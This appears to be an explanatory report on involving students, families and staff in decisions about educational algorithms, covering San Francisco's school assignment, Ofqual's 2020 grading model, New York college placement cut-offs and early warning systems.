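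The organisers influenced these results. The student leaders supplied 24 topics, including double standards among faculty, and participants added only one. The researchers merged and reworded the drafts, checked with participants that they had kept the meaning, and compared the drafts with published research. One student wanted to keep AI out of the early stages of design, but the researchers cited evidence that it can help there, and the final rules allow it for brainstorming. The organisers' influence may have improved the rules, but it also made them less purely the students' own.

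### Students and teachers in the same room

Separate sessions make it easier for people to speak but leave someone else to resolve the disagreements between the two sides. Undergraduate nursing students and their teachers instead worked together to design an AI tool that helps students reflect on their teamwork and communication after simulated medical emergencies and other exercises. They disagreed about whether the tool should serve teaching or learning goals, how much privacy to give up for useful feedback, and how much guidance should come from AI rather than people.

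Students who worked with teachers valued their help in refining ideas and matching them to the course's learning goals. The teachers were wary of involving students at first but came to see it as a way to give students more influence, and they learned more about using student data responsibly. The study did not include students designing alone for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the teachers guided the students' ideas and how much they steered them.

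A Swedish project suggests that participants have more influence over joint design when they can refuse to use the product. From 2020, a start-up developed a classroom platform with schools, and it needed teachers to keep using the platform. When teachers disliked daily questions about their own well-being, the company stopped asking them. Students had less bargaining power because they cannot easily refuse a platform their school has adopted. Workshops with students and teachers at an upper secondary school led to a dark display mode and a note-taking function. Meanwhile, the company turned its daily questions about students' well-being into a separate app.

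### Opinions without power

An institution can run any of these exercises without being bound by the results. Critics call this tokenism, because the institution gains the appearance of consent from the time and knowledge students give. The admissions study was tokenistic in its effects, though its researchers never promised a new process. The classroom rules were implemented only because the instructors had chosen to adopt them. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that their software cannot overcome differences in power and that leaders may still have to approve what a group decides.

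One response is to let students meet without staff. The Maryland workshops did this, and the students' admissions of rule-breaking suggest that it encouraged honesty. But the workshops had no comparison group with a teacher present, so the size of the effect is unknown. An honest discussion also doesn't oblige anyone to act on what students say.

Researchers can also pay participants. Seki and colleagues paid $20 an hour, or $220 for the whole series. The admissions study paid participants $80, and EARN paid them £20. Payment recognises the work and may help students who would otherwise lose wages, but none of these studies compared paid with unpaid participants. In PolicyCraft, participation counted towards students' grades, which secured attendance but made it less voluntary.

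An institution could also publish its reasons for rejecting a proposal. This would meet the Carnegie Endowment's condition that people can trace an outcome to the discussion, and would make inconvenient ideas harder to ignore. None of these studies tested publishing reasons for rejection. PolicyCraft came closest, since students could attach public reasons to their votes and the instructors circulated their rewritten rules for comment.

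Binding votes, a form of co-decision, would address the objection most directly, but these studies did not test them either. The PolicyCraft votes fed into official course rules, but the instructors merged and rewrote the winning proposals. A fair test would randomly assign some classes a binding vote and others an advisory one, then compare the rules they chose and how much students trusted them. For an early warning system, the institution would also need the legal power to hand over the decision.

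The earlier steps would matter more if the vote were binding. If the EARN teams had been a college committee with the final say, the college would have had to adopt a rule that ignored missed students, even though most members had privately wanted some check on errors. Before such a vote, a facilitator should show members what their compromise leaves out and let them rank the options privately again.

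## Consultation without control over the rules: San Francisco and England

The groups in those studies were small enough for members to talk to one another. Public authorities more often consult thousands of people through application forms and online surveys, and the answers may not affect the rule used to make decisions. San Francisco's school district has used families' ranked lists of schools to assign places under its current system since 2011. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, consulted the public in April 2020, before a statistical model replaced that summer's exam grades. Both systems applied a formula to children whose families had not chosen it, though neither predicted who would drop out.

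### How San Francisco turns rankings into places

Families applying for kindergarten can rank as many of the city's public elementary schools as they like. The San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) sets the number of seats and the priorities. Siblings of current pupils come first, then children from the areas whose schools have the lowest test scores, known as CTIP1 areas. Children who live near a school also get some priority there, and a lottery breaks ties.

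The district matches children to seats with a variant of top trading cycles, according to *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021). In each round, every child points to their favourite school that still has a seat, and every school points to the remaining child with the highest priority. Where the pointing forms a closed loop, each child in the loop gets a seat at the school they point to. This repeats with the children and seats that are left.

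Suppose three children apply to three schools with one seat each.

| Child | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Park | Hill | Bay |
| Ben | Hill | Park | Bay |
| Chloe | Park | Hill | Bay |

Ana has a sister at Hill, so she comes first there. Ben lives in a CTIP1 area, which puts him first at Park and Bay. At Park, the lottery has placed Chloe ahead of Ana.

1. Ana points to Park, Park points to Ben, Ben points to Hill, and Hill points to Ana. This is a loop, so Ana gets Park and Ben gets Hill.
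2. Only Bay has a seat left, and Chloe gets it.

Ana and Ben in effect swap priorities, and both get their first choice. Chloe gets her last choice, even though she ranked above Ana at Park. No other list would have helped her, because no school put her first while Park and Hill were still open. In general, families cannot gain by misreporting their preferences, a property called strategy-proofness. But it would be hard to persuade Chloe's parents that the result was fair, and their list had no influence on the priorities that produced it.

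### The assumptions that failed

The district had wanted the system to reduce racial isolation, widen access to good schools and be transparent. In December 2018 the Board of Education concluded that segregation had increased since the system began, and voted to design a new system. To find out what had gone wrong, Robertson and colleagues interviewed 13 parents, analysed 12 discussion threads on Reddit and examined 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017.

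The designers had assumed that families would trust the procedure once someone explained it, but none of the parents interviewed felt they clearly understood it. Many believed that "the lottery" was mostly or entirely random, although chance only breaks ties. "It could be bingo in the background for all I know," one said. Parents also traded tactics that strategy-proofness should have made pointless. One had heard that it was best to list as many schools as possible, and also that it was best to list only two.

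The system also assumed that all families could take part equally. There were 72 elementary programmes to research, and one parent compared the school tours to a full-time job. Families in CTIP1 areas listed 5.5 schools on average, other families 11.6, and White families 16.5. These differences may reflect how much time and information families had, but CTIP1 families also had less need for a long list, because 96% of them got their first choice, compared with 58% of other families.

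The priority for CTIP1 children was a great success judged by first choices, but only a partial one judged by the schools where they enrolled. On average, 45% of third-graders at those schools met the state standard in English, compared with about 32% at the children's neighbourhood schools and 57% at the schools where other children enrolled. A priority at a distant school is of little use to a family that cannot get there. One parent without a car, whose child had special needs, was offered a school three blocks uphill.

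Economists had also expected competition for pupils to improve schools. Instead, parents often relied on reputation and test scores, popular schools filled up, and others struggled to keep enough pupils. Local children had priority but were not guaranteed a place, because some schools had fewer seats than children living in their attendance area.

The interviews, unlike the application data, do not cover the whole city. Of the 12 parents who gave their background, one had a low income, none was Black, and all lived in households that included a graduate. The study is therefore good evidence that the system confused even advantaged parents, but weak evidence of why CTIP1 families chose the schools they did.

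### What a ranking cannot express

In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, an earlier paper about the same system, Robertson and Salehi (2020) argue that better explanations would not have been enough. They dispute three assumptions behind systems built on rankings: that people have fixed preferences, that these preferences capture everything people need, and that combining them produces what is best for the group.

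Chloe's parents might be happy with Bay if it had a language programme, or with Park if a bus went there, but the form has no space for either request. San Francisco's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted the district to create strong programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources and protect local children's access to them. A family that shares this view still has to rank the schools that exist. It appears to want school choice if it lists a distant school, or to be satisfied if it lists the local one.

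Families' first choices in San Francisco were already divided by race and income, so giving every child their first choice would still have produced segregated schools. A district that wants integration needs a method other than satisfying preferences more efficiently.

Robertson and Salehi still consider preferences a useful signal, and they make three proposals. Families could say how much they care about features such as distance or language programmes instead of ranking schools. They could also give their views on the rules, such as whether siblings or neighbours should get priority. The district could hold public deliberation, including about which features the form should list, and help people who lack transport or childcare to take part. With the new form alone, the district would still set the priorities, so the other two proposals matter more for control over the rules. None of the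 three has been tested in this setting.

Robertson and Salehi give an example of how evidence can change a rule. In 2014 Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, used simulations to show district decision-makers that giving local children priority over children from underserved areas would set back equitable access, and the proposal failed. They want families to be able to use such simulations too, because the simulations now mainly help the people who already make the decision.

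### Eight years of redesign

The district consulted widely after the 2018 vote. SFUSD's *Timeline of New Student Assignment Policy* (2023) lists 12 community workshops, 11 meetings of a board committee and dozens of other conversations with families and community groups. In December 2020 the board adopted a plan under which families would choose among schools in their own zone, but the district never put it into practice.

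The workshops did bring out an objection that would not appear in a ranked list. According to SFUSD's *Study Session 1 Recap* (2026), families in the Bayview, in the city's southeast, said in 2020 that the assignment rules would matter far less if every school were good. When the board returned to the subject in August 2026, it agreed that assignment rules were no substitute for strong schools, but it was again choosing between assignment rules.

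By October two options remained, and both guaranteed a place at a neighbourhood school. Option B also let families apply to any other school with room, while Option C let them apply only to citywide programmes, such as language immersion and schools that run from kindergarten to eighth grade. In a district survey of nearly 3,000 people, 72% said Option B would meet their needs and 48% said Option C would, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*. On 13 October the board chose Option C by five votes to two.

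The survey was consultation in the strict sense, and the district had not promised more. It stated on the survey form, *School Reorganization* (SFUSD, 2026), that staff would report families' answers "to help the Board give direction." Respondents could also say that both options would meet their needs, so the survey was not a vote between the two options.

The board had reasons to depart from the survey. Members who backed Option C argued that unrestricted choice favours families with the time to navigate the application system and leaves the schools they avoid short of pupils and money. Some parents feared instead that narrower choice would hurt lower-income families and those in the southeast. The 2017 data partly support that fear, because about three-quarters of the children with CTIP1 priority enrolled outside CTIP1 areas. These children have the most to lose if the promised investment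 in their local schools does not arrive.

According to the abstract reproduced in *School choice in San Francisco* (Roth, 2026), Lo, Mentzer and colleagues, who have worked with the district since 2019, simulated several policies and found that none was best on every goal. Better analysis would therefore not have settled which policy to choose. Zones with reserved places would spread disadvantaged pupils more evenly and keep schools close to home, but would reduce choice. Citywide choice with reserved places could reduce segregation further but would make assignments harder to predict.

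The October vote set a direction, not a final policy. According to SFUSD (2026), the board will take its final vote on 13 April 2027, and the new system will start with children who enrol in 2028–29. Until the vote, families can still try to influence the attendance boundaries, the tiebreakers and the investment plan. But Maxwell's *SFUSD to Replace School Lottery With Neighborhood-Based Enrollment System* (2026) reports that they are not expected to learn which school serves their address until spring. Survey respondents therefore judged a guaranteed place without knowing which school it would be at.

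### What Ofqual asked

In England the whole process took five months. On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled the summer's exams because of the pandemic. These included GCSEs, usually taken at 16, and A-levels, taken at 18 and used for university entrance. On 31 March the education secretary directed Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that the distribution of grades "follows a similar profile to that in previous years." On 3 April Ofqual announced that teachers would submit the grade each student would probably have achieved and rank the students within each grade.

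The public consultation opened only after this, and ran from 15 to 29 April. Its 42 questions were set out in Ofqual's *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020). The central issue was how to correct for some schools grading more generously than others. Ofqual cited research suggesting that about half of teachers' grades would be accurate, a third too generous and a sixth too harsh. Teachers were better at ranking students, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.85 between their rankings and actual results. Ofqual therefore proposed to keep the rankings but rely mainly on each school's past results to decide how many students got each grade.

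There were 12,623 responses to the online form. Ofqual published the totals in an analysis of the responses under the same title.

| Proposal | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Collect teachers' grades and rankings | 82% | 8% |
| Aims of the statistical correction | 89% | 5% |
| Emphasising schools' past results is likely to be fairest | 54% | 33% |

Ofqual asked about aims that were hard to oppose, such as giving students the grades they would most likely have achieved and protecting them from systematic disadvantage. Support for the method was 35 percentage points lower than support for the aims. Ofqual also asked whether to ignore upward or downward trends in a school's results, which students should get a grade, and what grounds for appeal to allow.

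Some respondents anticipated the problem. One teacher worried that students who would have excelled would be "unfairly penalised due to poor performance of their predecessors". Others pointed out that results at small schools vary greatly from year to year. These comments carried no more weight than the many that supported the proposal.

### How a school's past results limited its students' grades

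In its interim report on the summer's grades, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), Ofqual called its final model the direct centre-level performance approach. A "centre" is a school or college that enters students for exams. For an A-level subject with enough students, the model worked roughly as follows.

1. The exam board calculated the share of the school's recent students who had achieved each grade in that subject.
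2. It adjusted these shares if this year's students had done better or worse in their GCSEs than the earlier students had.
3. It gave out the resulting number of each grade in the order of the teachers' ranking.
4. It made further adjustments so that national results in the subject stayed close to the expected pattern.

If every student had GCSE results on record, the adjustment for a given grade was

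expected share = c + (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's past students who got the grade. The terms q, for this year's students, and p, for the past ones, are predictions based on how students with similar GCSEs did nationally.

Suppose a college has 20 physics students, and 10% of its physics students in earlier years got an A. Based on national patterns, 20% of those earlier students would have been expected to get an A, compared with 25% of this year's. The college's expected share this year is therefore 10% + (25% − 20%) = 15%, or three students. If the teachers submitted six As, the students ranked fourth, fifth and sixth get a B, before any national adjustment. The teachers' view that these students deserved an A does not affect the result. They could have got one only with a higher rank or at a college with better past results.

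The same limit meant that even an exceptional student could not get an A*, the highest grade, if nobody at the college had recently achieved one and the GCSE results of this year's students did not raise the expected share of A*s.

Past results were a poor guide for very small classes, so the exam boards relied partly or entirely on teachers' grades for these. Teachers' grades tended to be generous, which gave students in small classes an advantage. These classes were more common in private schools.

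### Results day and the reversal

Students received their A-level results on 13 August, the day Ofqual published its detailed explanation of the model. The model had lowered about 39% of teacher-assessed A-level grades in England, mostly by one grade, according to figures widely reported at the time.

Ofqual's own comparison is less clear-cut than many people's conclusion that the model had punished poorer students. *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reported similar levels of adjustment to teacher-assessed grades (CAGs) across socio-economic groups. The gap between teachers' grades and final grades was larger for better-off students at A and A*, but larger for poorer students at lower grades.

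But the complaint of the student ranked fourth in physics is about individual fairness, which similar averages do not establish. Two students with equally good work could get different grades because of how earlier students at their schools had done. The model most disadvantaged strong students in large classes at schools with weak past results, and a comparison of rich and poor students cannot separate out this group.

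Two weeks of consultation had left calculated grades as the sole basis for results. Students protested once they saw their results, and on 17 August, four days after they were published, the authorities abandoned that rule. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that students instead received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. Ofqual also withdrew guidance such as its *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020).

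### What was open and what was fixed

| | San Francisco's ranked lists | San Francisco's new system | England's 2020 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people could influence | Which existing school their child attended | Boundaries, tiebreakers and investment, until April 2027 | Details such as who got a grade and how appeals worked |
| What was already fixed | Priorities, seats and location of programmes | After October 2026, the direction towards neighbourhood schools | Teachers' grades and rankings as the raw material, and a national pattern close to earlier years' |
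| When people saw the effect on themselves | When the assignment letter arrived | Expected in spring 2027, with the new boundaries | Results day |

Ofqual did change its mind on a matter that it controlled. It had planned to give no grades to students in year 10 and below, who are mostly 15 or younger, but dropped the plan after schools, students and parents objected. The national pattern of grades, however, came from a minister, so a respondent who wanted to accept teachers' grades in full was arguing against an instruction that Ofqual had already received.

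Individual students had even less influence. Teachers could not tell them their submitted grade or rank, and students who tried to influence these decisions risked a malpractice investigation. In San Francisco, a family could at least reject a place and enter another round, though one parent who did so got the same result.

### Whether a broader consultation would have helped

A defender of Ofqual could reply that more consultation would have produced the same rule, and the responses support this. Parents and teachers were the two largest groups of respondents, and 59% of parents and 56% of teachers favoured relying on past results. Students were under-represented, with only 943 responses from those in year 11 or above, a group that included almost everyone due to take A-levels. But a binding vote of all respondents would have approved the model.

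Ofqual warned in its consultation paper that final grades would often differ from teachers' grades, and a careful reader could have inferred that perhaps a third would be lower. But the paper did not show respondents how the method would affect individual students, such as a strong student at a school with weak results. Ofqual could have applied the method to an earlier year, published examples of students who would have lost a grade, and then asked whether the rule was fair. People might still have said yes, because relying on teachers' grades also had drawbacks. Ofqual had warned that doing so would favour students at schools that graded generously and raise grades overall, and grades did rise after the reversal.

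San Francisco's history also makes it hard to predict what a wider vote would decide. *A Spatial Analysis of Voting on San Francisco's Student Assignment System* (Rice, Henderson and Hunter, 2017) reports that the city's voters narrowly rejected a measure favouring neighbourhood schools in 2011. Respondents to the 2026 survey also favoured the option with more choice, but they may not be the people who depend most on their local school. In August the board had asked staff for a plan to reach families the district seldom hears from, including those who had left or never applied.

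A vote with more participants can also approve a rule that harms a small minority. Even if most parents had agreed to the method, the physics student would still have lost an A because of earlier students' results. A right to appeal on that ground might have helped, but Ofqual had proposed to allow appeals only over wrong data or mistakes in calculating, assigning or communicating a grade.

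## Who sets the cut-off score: college course placement

Ofqual asked thousands of people about its method without showing them how it would affect individual students. When seven community colleges in New York changed how they placed new students in maths and English courses, they involved only staff, but those staff saw projections of the effects of each possible cut-off.

### A choice that needs no statistician

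Choosing a cut-off takes little technical knowledge once an analyst has worked out the consequences. This table uses invented figures for a college that has 1,000 new students, 200 of whom will drop out, and sets aside two hours of advising for each flagged student.

| Flag students whose risk is at least | Flagged | False alarms | Missed students | Advising hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 240 | 40 | 800 |
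| 40% | 200 | 90 | 90 | 400 |
| 60% | 80 | 20 | 140 | 160 |

Lowering the cut-off from 40% to 20% would find 50 more future dropouts, but it would also produce 150 more false alarms and take 400 more hours. Students and advisers can judge whether that is worthwhile as well as a statistician can, and they may know more about how a false alarm affects someone.

Each cut-off also implies a view of how bad the two errors are. Let F be the harm of a false alarm and M the harm of missing a student. For a student whose risk of dropping out is p, flagging has an expected harm of (1 − p)F and not flagging has an expected harm of pM. The two are equal when

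p = F/(F + M)

Setting the cut-off at 20% therefore means treating a missed student as four times as bad as a false alarm. At 60%, it means treating a false alarm as one and a half times as bad as a missed student. The formula assumes that flagged students get help that works, which has to be tested in trials of early warning systems. A committee that also limited the gap between groups would need the same table for each group.

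### What the New York faculty saw

American community colleges admit almost anyone who has finished high school. Most then use a placement test to decide who may start college-level maths and English. The other students must first take remedial courses, which cost tuition but earn no credit towards a degree. Here a false alarm is a student sent to a remedial course who would have passed the college-level one, and a missed student is one who goes straight into the college-level course and fails.

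Barnett, Bergman and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple Measures Placement Using Data Analytics*, used past records from five of the colleges to estimate that the existing system had misplaced 32% to 50% of students in maths and 43% to 52% in English. False alarms outnumbered missed students everywhere except in maths at one college.

The researchers built a separate model for each college and subject, using the records of students who had enrolled between 2011 and 2014. A typical model was

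chance of passing = α + β₁ × high school grade average + β₂ × placement test score + other terms

The other terms included the years since a student had left school and the type of diploma. College staff agreed that "passing" would mean a grade of C or better (Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez, 2024, *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*). Faculty in each department then chose the lowest chance of passing that would let a student into the college-level course.

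To help colleges choose a cut-off, the researchers gave each one a spreadsheet of projections for many options. The first three columns below come from a hypothetical example for English. The last column was not in the example but is calculated from the two before it.

| Lowest chance of passing | Share placed in the college-level course | Share of those who pass | Passes per 100 students tested |
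|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 40% | 60% | 24 |
| 45% | 75% | 60% | 45 |
| 55% | 60% | 65% | 39 |
| 65% | 20% | 70% | 14 |

A department that wanted the highest pass rate would choose 65%, although far fewer students would then pass. The example left out students in remedial courses who would have passed, and did not show results separately for any group.

Barnett and colleagues report that many faculty kept either the pass rate or the share of students placed in college-level courses close to its past level. Bergman and colleagues mention only the pass-rate approach. In the example, keeping the pass rate at 60% would nearly double the number of students in the college-level course, while keeping the share of students placed in it at 40% would mainly change which students got in.

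Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan (2023) show in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment* that colleges' cut-offs varied widely. The range was 26% to 73% in maths, where five colleges used the new method, and 45% to 67% in English, where all seven did. A student with a 50% chance of passing would have gone straight into college-level maths at one college and into a remedial course at another.

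Kopko and colleagues describe the maths cut-offs as higher than the English ones, but at three of the five colleges the maths percentage was lower. Their description fits the results better than the percentages do, because the new method admitted few extra students in maths and many in English. A low cut-off can still exclude most students if the model gives most of them a low chance of success, so a committee needs to see how many students each cut-off affects.

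Students had no recorded part in these choices. Each college gave the work to a group of faculty and staff, and at some colleges even staff felt there had been too little discussion, partly because of the research timetable. Students could opt out of the study, and 856 of 14,273 did. The colleges did not tell the remaining students which method had placed them. Students also no longer saw a test score, which left some unsure how the college had placed them and whether to retake the test.

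### Results over nine terms

The trial covered 12,796 students who arrived between autumn 2016 and autumn 2017. The colleges placed a randomly chosen half with the new method and the rest with their existing system, usually the ACCUPLACER test. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups are probably due to the placement method. A federal review, the What Works Clearinghouse's *Multiple Measures Placement Using Data Analytics* (2019), found that the study of the first intake met its standards without reservations.

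Kopko and colleagues followed the students for nine terms, or four and a half years, the longest follow-up of the trial.

| | Existing system | New method | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | | | |
| Placed in college-level course | 46.2% | 79.9% | +33.7 |
| Passed it in the first term | 28.1% | 34.7% | +6.6 |
| Passed it within nine terms | 50.6% | 52.7% | +2.1 |
| **Maths** | | | |
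| Placed in college-level course | 36.9% | 43.4% | +6.5 |
| Passed it in the first term | 14.9% | 16.7% | +1.8 |
| Passed it within nine terms | 39.3% | 40.5% | +1.2 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the last. Much of the early advantage in English disappeared as students in the other group finished their remedial courses. The first report was also more encouraging, with a first-term gain of 12.5 points in English for the first intake alone.

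Bergman and colleagues found that students placed by the new method earned about half a credit more than the others in their first term, or 1.3 credits more if the method placed them in both subjects. After nine terms, the two groups no longer differed significantly in college credits earned, and 21% of each had received a certificate or degree.

### Access mattered more than accuracy

These averages include many students whom both methods would have placed in the same course. In English, the new method moved 44% of students up to the college-level course and 7% down to a remedial one. In maths, it moved 16% up and 10% down. The researchers knew where each method would place every student, so they could take only the students on whom the methods disagreed and compare those placed by one method with those placed by the other.

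Students whom the new method moved up were 7 percentage points more likely to pass college-level English within nine terms than similar students whom the existing system sent to remedial courses, and 8 points more likely to pass maths. Those it moved down were 7 points less likely to pass English and 5 points less likely to pass maths. Litschwartz, Cullinan and Hill (2024), in *College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment*, estimated the harm in maths at 3.4 points and could not rule out that it was zero.

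Litschwartz and colleagues conclude that the new method's gains came from sending more students to college-level courses. If the gains had come from matching students to the right course, the students moved down should also have benefited from the extra preparation. The researchers combined the New York trial with a similar one in Minnesota and Wisconsin, covering 29,999 students at 12 colleges. Across both trials, the students moved up earned about two more credits over nine terms. Those with high school averages below 3.0 (a B) gained at least as much as the others.

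The new method was better than the test at predicting who would pass. Students whom only the new method would have placed in college-level courses had pass rates at least 10 points higher than students whom only the test would have placed there. But predicting who will pass is different from predicting who will benefit from a remedial course. A student with a 40% chance of passing now may have a smaller chance after a discouraging extra term. Bergman and colleagues estimate that only 10% of students in maths and 6% in English would benefit from the remedial course, so a method designed around benefit would place even more students in college-level courses.

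Colleges still have some reason for caution. Students who were moved up attempted about five more college credits than their counterparts but earned only about three more, so a good part of the extra work and tuition brought them no credit. A few instructors noticed a wider range of ability in their classes, though many noticed no change. Students well below both cut-offs took remedial courses under either method, so comparing the students who moved cannot show how far a college could safely lower its cut-off.

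The cut-off also affects how much students and colleges pay. Kopko and colleagues estimate that the new method saved $140 per student overall, mainly because students took fewer remedial courses. Students saved about $80 each, but colleges spent an extra $70 per student on placement and lost some tuition income, so they probably did not save money overall. A college may therefore have a financial reason to keep a high cut-off even when a lower one would help its students.

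### Results by race and sex

In the first term, the new method placed more students from every group in college-level courses, according to Bergman and colleagues. In maths, the increase was larger for women than for men, and smaller for Hispanic students than for White students. In English, it was larger for Black students than for White students.

The differences in who eventually passed college-level English look substantial.

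| Passed within nine terms | Existing system | New method | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black students | 41.7% | 46.0% | +4.3 |
| Hispanic students | 54.1% | 57.3% | +3.2 |
| White students | 60.6% | 60.1% | −0.5 |
| Women | 54.8% | 58.2% | +3.4 |
| Men | 47.1% | 48.0% | +0.9 |

On these figures, the gap between White and Black students fell from 19 points to 14. But only the gains for Black students and women were statistically significant, and Kopko and colleagues found no reliable difference in effects between groups. In maths, no racial group had a significant gain by the ninth term. Women gained 2.2 points, which was marginally significant, and men gained 0.1. Litschwartz and colleagues also found no clear group differences among the students moved up, but they could have missed differences smaller than about 6 to 15 points.

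Bergman and colleagues used another fairness measure, close to equalized odds, that compares the placements of students who would do equally well in the college-level course. They found that, by this measure, the existing placement tests discriminated against several under-represented groups, and much more than the new models did. The models did not use race or sex, but they relied heavily on high school grades, which were missing for about 38% of the students in the trial. Kopko and colleagues warn that older and immigrant students may be unable to supply transcripts, and suggest letting students report their own grades.

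### Staff-chosen cut-offs on both sides

The trial measured the effect of replacing one placement method with another at these colleges. The gains cannot be credited to staff involvement, because the colleges had also chosen the cut-offs for their existing tests. No group of students had cut-offs set by outside experts, or by a committee that included students.

The trial also cannot fully separate the effect of the new information from that of the more generous cut-offs. Lowering the cut-off on the old test might have produced similar gains, but no group in the trial was placed this way. Kopko and colleagues attribute the larger effects in English to more generous cut-offs there, which is plausible given the results for students who moved up. But the old system also had more room for improvement in English, where placement test scores typically explained less than 1% of the variation in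 who passed, compared with about 10% in maths.

Faculty may have limited the gains. Litschwartz and colleagues note that they generally set cut-offs high enough to avoid a large rise in college-level placements. Nobody consulted the students, who pay for remedial courses and might have accepted a greater risk of failing in return for an earlier start in college-level courses.

To find out, researchers could give the same projections, including false alarms, to randomly formed panels of faculty, of faculty and students together, and of outside experts. Comparing the cut-offs they chose would be fairly cheap. Comparing the effects on students would take many more than seven colleges, because each college provides only one cut-off to compare, however many students it places.

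## Teachers and advisers acting on predictions

In the New York trial, the cut-off determined which course a student started in. In most early warning systems, advisers and teachers instead decide what, if anything, to do about each flag. Researchers call this a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews, overrides or acts on a prediction before it affects a student.

Schools and colleges have tried at least four versions.

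| Design | What staff may know that the model doesn't | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers see a score and decide freely | Money trouble, illness, plans to transfer | They have no time to act, or no useful help to offer |
| A school team follows a set review process | Why attendance fell, and what the school has already tried | The process takes too long, so the team skips steps |
| Staff can override a score | Errors in the records, recent changes | They trust the score too much, or override it more often for one group |
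| Teachers use a live classroom tool designed with them | A student's mood, and what is out of character | They keep returning to the same students |

The designs overlap, since an adviser who decides freely can also ignore the score.

### Advisers who decide for themselves

*Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (Plak and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised field experiment in which a large Dutch university gave its student counsellors risk information about individual first-year students. The system identified at-risk students accurately, but counselling that used it neither reduced dropout nor improved academic performance. Plak and colleagues suggest that counsellors might also need feedback they can act on and recommended ways of counselling. The experiment did not test this, but it is a reasonable guess, because counsellors can use a risk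 score to decide whom to call but not to work out what to say.

Staff may also keep working as they did before a tool was introduced. *Understanding the Impact of Data-Driven Tools on Advising Practice and Student Support* found no measurable change in advising after a large public university released a student-success dashboard. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in employment services, where caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers.

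Two American universities had better results. Liu and colleagues report that at one of them, Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. Advisers there did much more than follow alerts. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which examined their decisions, describes discretion as a "bridge" between a prediction and effective help. About two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly targeted with information that the algorithm lacked, according to the summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), and advising style also affected students' outcomes. The 7-point gain is the effect of the whole programme, so it doesn't measure how much the predictions contributed.

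At Indiana University's Indianapolis campus, advisers received a much simpler score. *Incorporating an LMS Learning Analytic into Proactive Advising* (Rust and Motz, 2025) tested it in a randomised experiment. According to Unizin, the university consortium whose data platform the project used, the score uses three numbers from the course website Canvas: assignments submitted, assignments due and active minutes. Advisers can easily discuss these numbers with students. If a student has submitted four of nine assignments, the adviser can ask about the other five.

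Advisers contacted students in the treatment group, who then submitted more work, earned higher grades that term and had fewer low grades and withdrawals than the comparison group. Unizin (2025) reports that their odds of returning the next semester were 80% higher. The difference in return rates is smaller than that figure may suggest. If 80% of the comparison group had returned (odds of 4 to 1), odds 80% higher (7.2 to 1) would mean that about 88% of the treatment group returned, which would still be a large effect. The Indiana score may have helped more than the Dutch one because it pointed to things a student could do that week, but the two trials also differed in their students and the help offered.

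Staff knowledge can also improve predictions. In *Actionable Analytics the Ethical Way*, Fiorini, Samala and colleagues (2026) found that instructors' reports on students in the first three weeks of a course at Indianapolis strongly predicted final grades. The university had required these reports by week six, but the provost moved the deadline for lower-level courses to the start of week four so that advisers would have them sooner.

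### School teams with a set process

High schools more often give flags to a team of the kind described in Frazelle and Nagel's guide, and the team chooses from a list of interventions. REL Northwest (2021), a federally funded research laboratory, gives as examples a daily check-in with a staff member for a student with poor attendance and individual coaching for a student with several warning signs.

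The largest trial of this approach tested the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System (EWIMS). Schools using EWIMS follow seven steps, which run from assigning roles and reviewing data to choosing help, monitoring students and refining the process (REL Midwest, *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*). Faria, Sorensen and colleagues randomly assigned 73 high schools in three Midwestern states, 37 to adopt EWIMS in 2014/15 and 36 to continue as usual for a year (*Getting students on track for graduation*, 2017). The schools had 37,671 students in their first or second year of high school.

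| Result after one year | EWIMS schools | Other schools | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of school time | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Failed one or more courses | 21% | 26% | Yes |
| Had a grade average of 2.0 or lower | 17% | 19% | No |
| Suspended at least once | 9% | 9% | No |
| Too few credits to graduate in four years | 14% | 14% | No |

According to the original report, EWIMS reduced course failure by 5 percentage points, or about 900 students across the EWIMS schools, though secondary accounts disagree about whether it did. Average grades were also significantly higher in EWIMS schools (2.98 against 2.87) when the researchers compared averages instead of counting students at or below 2.0.

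It is less clear how EWIMS achieved this. Nearly all the schools implemented little of the seven-step process, and staff found it time-intensive, according to the American Institutes for Research. EWIMS schools were more likely to have a dedicated team, but they did not review data more often or offer more kinds of help. Making particular people responsible for particular students may have helped, though the trial can't confirm this. The trial also did not follow students to graduation.

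A second trial gave schools more staff time. Mac Iver, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficacy Study of a Ninth-Grade Early Warning Indicator Intervention*, studied 41 high schools in one state. Schools in the treatment group got a half-time facilitator with a background in education or social work. Under the plan described in the Institute of Education Sciences' *Getting Students to the Finish Line* (2012), the facilitator would bring current data to a team of teachers, counsellors and others every two weeks. The institute put the cost of the facilitator and outside support at about $44,000 per school a year.

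The researchers had named two main outcomes in advance, the attendance rate and the share of ninth-grade credits earned. Neither improved significantly. Fewer students in the treatment schools were chronically absent, but the difference in course failure was not significant.

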